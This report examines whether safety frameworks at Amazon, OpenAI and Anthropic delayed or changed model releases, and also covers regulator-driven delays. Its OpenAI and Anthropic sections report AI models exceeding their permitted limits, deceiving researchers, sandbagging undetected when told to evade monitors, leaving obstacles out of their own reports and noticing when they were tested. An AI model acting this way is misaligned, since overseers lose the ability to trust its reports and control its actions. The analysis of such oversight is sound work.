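- Automated benchmarks measure what the model knows and what it can do. They are cheap to repeat and easy to compare between models, but a model can know a lot about pathogens without being able to guide someone through making one.
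- Expert red-teamers can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions can't do.
- Uplift studies come closest to the wording of the weapons threshold, because they measure the difference a model makes to somebody attempting the task.

Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release, but published this evaluation about two months after the model went on sale. Amazon may still have tested the model before release, and its framework, like Google's, allows the results to be published afterwards.

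Amazon later put Nova 2.0 Lite through the same process. For the weapons threshold, it used automated tests, which ranged from recall of basic facts to complex procedures, and uplift studies by independent evaluators. It made that model generally available too. Amazon has told the OECD, which collects companies' reports under the G7's voluntary code of conduct, that it evaluates its Nova models against the framework's thresholds.

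Both launches belong under "documented only". Amazon tested its model for the dangerous abilities named in its framework and published a conclusion, which Microsoft didn't do for MAI-Thinking-1. Nothing suggests that the tests changed when either model launched or who could use it.

### What a finding of "below threshold" can show

Nova Premier wasn't among the strongest models on the market in spring 2025, so it may have passed simply because it was fairly harmless.

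Amazon would also get the same result if it had set its threshold too high to matter. Suppose a hypothetical model, Marlin, raises a chemistry graduate's chance of making a known weapon from 5% to 15%. Under Microsoft's framework, that is probably meaningful help to someone with a science education, so Marlin would rate high and need further safeguards before release. Marlin might well pass under Amazon's framework, because someone who fails 85% of the time can't "reliably" produce a weapon. But if many graduates tried, Marlin would triple the number who succeeded.

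Amazon could answer that its threshold is meant for the most severe risks, and that it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests whatever the test result. There is also no agreement on where to set thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which both companies belong, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks "can be challenging".

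The tests could also have understated what the models can do, because a determined attacker with more time or better tools may get more out of a model than the testers did. A narrow pass is therefore much less reassuring than a wide one. To tell them apart, readers need the scores and a failing score that was stated before the tests.

Amazon could settle much of this by running its tests on stronger models that it hosts, with the developers' permission. Some developers have already concluded that, without safeguards, they can't rule out serious weapons risks from their own models. If those models crossed Amazon's threshold and Nova didn't, the finding that Nova is safe would be much more convincing. If they all stayed well below it, either the other developers are too cautious or Amazon's threshold is too high.

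## OpenAI's pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

Microsoft is not publicly known to have delayed a model because of its own safety framework, but it partly owns OpenAI, which says it has delayed one because of its framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next flagship model under that framework. In September, it held back the model after that one, which it had planned to launch in October.

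Stopping training and delaying a release are different decisions. A company can stop training for two weeks and still release the model on time, so a pause affects the public only if it is long enough to delay the release. A company can also finish a model and then decline to release it.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had built their own copies.

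The first well-known case of a company holding back a language model for safety ended after nine months, when OpenAI published the full model. OpenAI had cited its 2018 charter, in which it predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. But the charter set no threshold for withholding a model or releasing it later. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Its defenders thought it was sensible to practise restraint on a fairly harmless model before anyone built a dangerous one.

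### High, Critical and the competitor clause

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

| Level | General meaning | Cyber threshold | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
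| High | The model makes existing routes to severe harm easier | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| Critical | The model opens up new routes to severe harm | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Have adequate safeguards during development as well |

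OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

A High rating doesn't usually stop a launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes the company's decision to treat the new product as High for biological and chemical risk and release it with the matching safeguards. Critical is much stricter. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

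The April 2025 revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

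Like Google's exception for risks that rival models already pose, this clause allows one company's carelessness to lower the standard for others. The conditions help, since OpenAI can't use the clause quietly or let its safeguards fall below those of the rival it is responding to. But staying slightly ahead of a rival with very poor safeguards isn't much of a limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has grown. It doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause in 2026.

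OpenAI had already delayed one release for safety tests under the revised framework. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model planned for the following week, saying the company needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". It was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Before releasing the weights in August, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the framework's High threshold. The tests were appropriate because weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. However, Altman didn't cite the framework in his post, and the Chinese company Moonshot had released a strong open model the same week, which gave OpenAI another reason to delay.

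### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI held back training or releases several times between July and October 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Training or release | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after a July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Training | The incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra without the new security controls | Training and testing | The framework |
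| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | The incident and the framework |
| August to 3 September | The launch of GPT-6 Astra | Release | The framework |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Training | A second incident |
| Announced 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Release | Test results and researchers' concerns |

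### The August slowdown

In July, OpenAI's agents exceeded their permitted limits in an incident that affected another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) on its latest models for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI reported a separate concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

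Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the July incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for the company's slowdown. OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that many other jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Under the new monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false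 alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

The incident best explains the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) linked the two, and OpenAI did too in September, without mentioning the rating. Astra played no part in the incident, so the pause is not evidence that the Critical threshold worked.

The restrictions of 7 August are much better evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's actions. OpenAI had written the rule more than a year earlier, cited it within a day of its finding, and applied the new controls to the model that triggered it. The incident had probably made everyone at the company more willing to stop work, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI singled out Astra.

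Whether OpenAI followed the rule strictly is less clear, because the 2025 text called for a halt to development and OpenAI let some Astra work continue. One defence is that the company had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, so the duty to halt didn't yet apply. Another is that it had already specified the new controls and paused only the work that lacked them. Both are reasonable, but accepting either means a company can continue a lot of work under a rule that seems to require it to stop.

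OpenAI also faced political pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news story on the congressman's website, described US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. That pressure could explain why OpenAI publicised the slowdown so quickly, but it is a less convincing explanation for expensive changes to internal systems that lawmakers could hardly inspect.

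### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. OpenAI had restarted the large training run, meant for future versions of Astra, on 28 August.

Strong evidence supported the rating. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI reasoned that to release such a model, it had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

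Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to go beyond its task 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. Ordinary users got it with extra checks that could interrupt legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

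This launch counts as delayed and changed in form, and the framework is the best explanation for both. The main weakness is that OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders have to take its word that there was a delay. Four weeks is also a short time to design, build and test safeguards for a new level of danger, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient.

At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this under such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The result should still have made OpenAI hesitate, because monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release.

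### The pause from 20 September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after an internal research model exceeded its permitted limits. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, with tighter security and no internet access during training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. (The story, from Reuters, dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th.)

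The incident is enough to explain this pause. OpenAI isn't reported to have cited a threshold in the framework, and nothing suggests that a new capability rating prompted the decision. In August, however, the company had said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The September pause fits that promise, although OpenAI hadn't said publicly what evidence would be enough.

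OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new controls and how the company used its own models to look for weaknesses in them. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It isn't clear whether they found these before or after training resumed. If they found them afterwards, OpenAI restarted with gaps in its defences, which would be an argument for getting outsiders' results before restarting.

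### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

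Beaumont called this a delay, but other reports called it a cancellation. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October launch. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, gave a similar account, citing The New York Times.

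The best explanation for the delay is that the test results worried the researchers. Poor performance delayed Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro and Meta's Behemoth, but it doesn't explain this delay, because OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

The framework's role is harder to establish. A Critical rating alone couldn't have blocked the release, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with the same rating that month. But OpenAI had also said that safeguards for a Critical model must deal with harmful actions the model takes on its own. A model that kept exceeding its instructions could fail that requirement. "The bar" may have meant this requirement, but it could equally have meant an internal standard that OpenAI has never published. Jain's reported statement doesn't identify the rule. OpenAI gave a safety reason at the time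 but no clause that outsiders could check, so the decision only partly satisfies the third of the four questions.

The September incident probably also contributed. It would have made any sign of unauthorised behaviour look more serious, and the pause in training would have made the model hard to correct in time for October.

Political pressure could have influenced the announcement. AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. Companies were under pressure to answer for how people could misuse their models, and having just held back a model would put OpenAI in a better position at the meeting. But the Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. The government has asked for delays to some other launches, but it doesn't appear to have asked for this one.

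The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and the company had released two more GPT-6 models the previous week. The decision would have been a harder test if OpenAI had fallen behind its competitors and GPT-6.1 Astra had been its only way to catch up.

### What OpenAI released instead

GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't appear to have reached the public. In October OpenAI published a safety document, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but it covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as the company's new frontier model. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra.

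The new version did not behave clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety report, quoted the company's finding that the two models performed similarly on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The new version was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for its ability to improve AI. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models improve.

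OpenAI disclosed these problems and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6.2 Astra could still be much safer than the version it replaced, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't compare the two or work out what safety standard a model had to meet for release.

That also makes the outcome hard to classify. If OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and built 6.2 separately, it blocked a finished or nearly finished flagship model for safety reasons, which none of the four technology giants is publicly known to have done since making its commitments. If 6.2 is a corrected version of 6.1, OpenAI delayed the model by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it had planned to launch.

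## Anthropic's restricted releases and training delay

Two months after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. Anthropic, whose investors include Amazon and Google, was the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most other companies' frameworks follow the same basic design.

Anthropic has held models back or restricted them several times, but its reasons have changed. In 2025 it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because a published rule required them. In 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause, and then restricted or delayed several models, although its policy doesn't appear to have required it to.

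### The original rule and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic designed the policy in September 2023 to tie stronger models to stronger safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about future models.

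In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

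Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when that version was eight days old. The relevant threshold was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed it, but could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The most visible were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also guarded the model's weights more tightly.

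Anthropic (2026) later explained why it had been so hard to tell whether its models crossed the threshold. The models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

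Opus 4 is good evidence that a framework can change how a company releases a model. Anthropic had written the rule beforehand, cited it at launch and applied stricter safeguards than it had to any earlier model. It says it developed the classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic would probably have added some filtering anyway, but classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company without such a rule would have had reasons to put them off. The launch counts as changed in form, though nothing suggests that it was late.

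Anthropic adjusted its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. In version 2.2, it stopped requiring protection of the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal them. It reasoned that the main danger was many people using jailbreaks to bypass its safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This reasoning is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

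### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also removed the language that had implied a pause.

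Its main reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also gave three practical reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act when a model approached one.
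- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy. Instead, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports explaining its reasons for going ahead with its models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them.

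The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

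Williams and Freund still thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing such a model would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. Anthropic would face much less if it acknowledged the high risk in a report and defended the release. They worried that other companies would drop the promise too, without adopting the new reports. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

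Others objected more to the broken trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding.

They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

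That is a reasonable defence of the 2026 text, but it makes the 2023 text look worse. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, anyone reassured by the promise was mistaken for more than two years. Anthropic also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it was tested. Meta removed the duty to stop from its framework six weeks later, although there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

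### When the current policy requires a delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it sets out four thresholds:

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
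| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, including those who might steal the weights |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Show that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
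| Replace Anthropic's research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and have outsiders review its risk report | Show that neither state-backed users, malicious employees nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

For the first threshold, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. For the fourth, which covers the most powerful systems, it says it can't guarantee how safe they will be.

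Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that reach the fourth threshold. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

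In other situations, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It added that sentence in version 3.1, on 2 April, and described it as mostly a clarification. A pause is still possible under this wording, but nobody outside the company can show that Anthropic failed to consider one, so outsiders could hardly ever tell if it broke the commitment.

### Restricted access to Mythos

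Five days after version 3.1 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. It had already found serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

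The policy didn't require this, since none of its four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed hacking only as an ability that Anthropic was still assessing, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed that reference in version 3.0. Anthropic said at the time that the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

This was a larger restriction than the one on Opus 4. Anthropic kept its most capable model from nearly all its customers and gave a safety reason at the time. Google similarly restricted Gemini 4 Argon that autumn, but opened it to everyone after 13 days.

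The safety reason for the restricted release is convincing, since the partners were the companies whose software most needed repair. Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell, or lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. The release therefore counts as changed in form, probably for safety reasons. It is evidence that Anthropic's management was cautious, but not that the written policy worked.

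### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began arguing for slower development before the November delay. On 1 September Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported an earlier, partial pause after the company's own model misbehaved. Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if that incident had happened to it, but added that pacing did not mean halting training.

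On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The headlines differed on what the company had delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote about training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote about releases. Both were right, because Amodei announced several separate measures:

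| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
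| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Not stated | To finish testing and strengthen monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To take a first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a release. But in the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the six weeks apply only to pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The model is unlikely to be ready for months, and Anthropic hasn't announced a release date, so outsiders may never learn whether the pause delayed its launch.

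The pause on general releases got less attention, but it is more relevant to whether safety concerns change launches. Amodei wrote that it meant "pushing back some model launches". He gave a specific safeguard as the reason, which is more than most companies offer. But in the passage Johnson quotes, he doesn't name the models or give their planned dates or the standard the classifiers have to meet. The launches count as delayed, though outsiders can't verify the delays.

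#### How much the training delay cost

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident at Anthropic had caused the training delay, and that the company wasn't reacting to a credible concern about one. That fits his September essay, in which he changed his mind largely because of another company's incident. He also wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

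He called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) was much less impressed by the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities. The model of AI progress he uses at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that it would set back their arrival by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and most of it will still be useful in January. Both claims can be true, since six weeks may matter to Anthropic's competitive position without doing much to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

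A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training stages. Others replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, and that Anthropic was making other sacrifices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those moves take people away from other work and are hard to explain as part of a planned gap between training runs, so the shift in priorities looks genuine even if the exact length of the delay is impossible to check.

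Investors didn't treat the news as a setback for Anthropic, which had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days. Its shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company also had reasons to want good publicity, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it.

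### Did a rule require the delay?

Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the November training delay. When Anthropic is ahead, the policy requires a delay only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei himself argued that competitors are only months apart. The policy also requires Anthropic to match careful competitors, but only if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, which would be hard to find after OpenAI's incidents that summer and autumn.

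Both duties also depend on a model reaching the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic may be close to. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but it measures overall progress in AI capabilities against the pace without significant help from AI. Anthropic had narrowed the threshold in July by clarifying that a model doesn't cross it if AI's help only keeps overall progress from slowing down. Even if a model had crossed the threshold, the conditions about competitors would still have had to be met.

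In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei cited no threshold or clause. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models, and described the company's actions as voluntary steps that "we hope to formalize over time". The decision is consistent with the policy's sentence about strongly considering a pause, but Anthropic could also have started training in November without violating the policy.

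Discretion has some advantages. Anthropic's management did more in November than its rules required, and it could respond to a danger that no threshold covered. A rigid rule might have forced a pause over an ambiguous biology test and done nothing about weak security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sceptical of relying on the company's judgment. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests, and that the standard it sets for the industry is far too low.

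For anyone relying on the promise, such as a government deciding whether it needs a law, the difference matters most when caution would hurt Anthropic's business. Suppose that in January Anthropic's security has improved less than it hoped, and a competitor has just released a better model. Amodei could say he was satisfied and start training. Outsiders couldn't show that he had broken a commitment, because Anthropic hasn't published what would satisfy him. Under the 2023 policy, they could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place.

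Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Part of their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which could make its judgment easier to trust, but they can't check that judgment against an unwritten standard.

Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework could give governments a proposal without binding Anthropic itself. Anthropic (2026) updated the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy on 2 December, two days after Amodei's essay, but the July version of the policy was still current.

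## Launches delayed by regulators and governments

European privacy law delayed Google's Bard and Meta's assistant, and Meta withheld some Llama models from European users because it feared trouble under the same law. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. The pressure in these cases came from outside the companies, whereas Anthropic chose the length of its training delay and could have shortened it without breaking any rule.

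The European cases were mostly about personal data and legal uncertainty, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. They still show that a launch can be delayed when someone outside the company has the power to block it.

### Bard and the Irish regulator

Google opened Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, but not in the EU, where it planned to launch in the week of 12 June. On 13 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's lead privacy regulator in the EU, said that Bard would not launch that week and that it had not received a detailed briefing or a data protection impact assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to write such an assessment, which sets out a product's privacy risks, for risky uses of personal data.

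Bard launched on 13 July, about a month late. By then, Google had told users more about what it did with their data and given them more control over it. It also agreed to report to the commission after three months.

Few of the voluntary cases are this clear. The law had applied since 2018, Google missed a known date, and the regulator named the missing document at the time. Poor performance or a shortage of computing power can't explain the delay, because Google had opened Bard to most of the world in May. But the delay did little to address the dangerous or false statements that Google's reviewers had worried about in March, because the commission enforces privacy law and Google's changes concerned privacy.

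### Meta's assistant and its multimodal models

From 26 June 2024, Meta planned to train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, acting with other European regulators, asked Meta to delay the training. Meta postponed it on 14 June. The company said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being.

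The assistant began to reach Europe on 20 March 2025, nine months later, as a text-only chatbot. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. It could therefore apparently have launched a similar chatbot in 2024 without using their posts, which weakens the case that the regulator caused the delay. Meta may have been waiting for clearer rules, or hoping that withholding the product would put pressure on the regulators. It began training on European posts in May 2025, after giving people clearer notices and an easier way to object.

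Meta also withheld models that no regulator had blocked. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its concern was again the GDPR, not the AI Act. Yet Meta planned to release the model in Britain, where the data protection law was nearly identical, so it evidently expected the regulators there to behave differently.

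When Llama 3.2 came out that September, its licence let people in the EU use the small text models but not the two that could process images. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the image models. Both Llama 4 models could process images, so the EU exclusion in April 2025 covered the whole release. Meta doesn't appear to have lifted the restriction on either generation.

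The exclusion also helped Meta politically. Six days before the Llama 3.2 release, Zuckerberg and other executives published an open letter calling for clearer European rules on AI. Legal risk and lobbying could both have influenced the decision, and nobody outside Meta can say how much each mattered.

### The order against Anthropic

The American delays concerned hacking, which is much closer to the dangers that safety frameworks cover. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The order stated that it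 did not authorise mandatory licensing.

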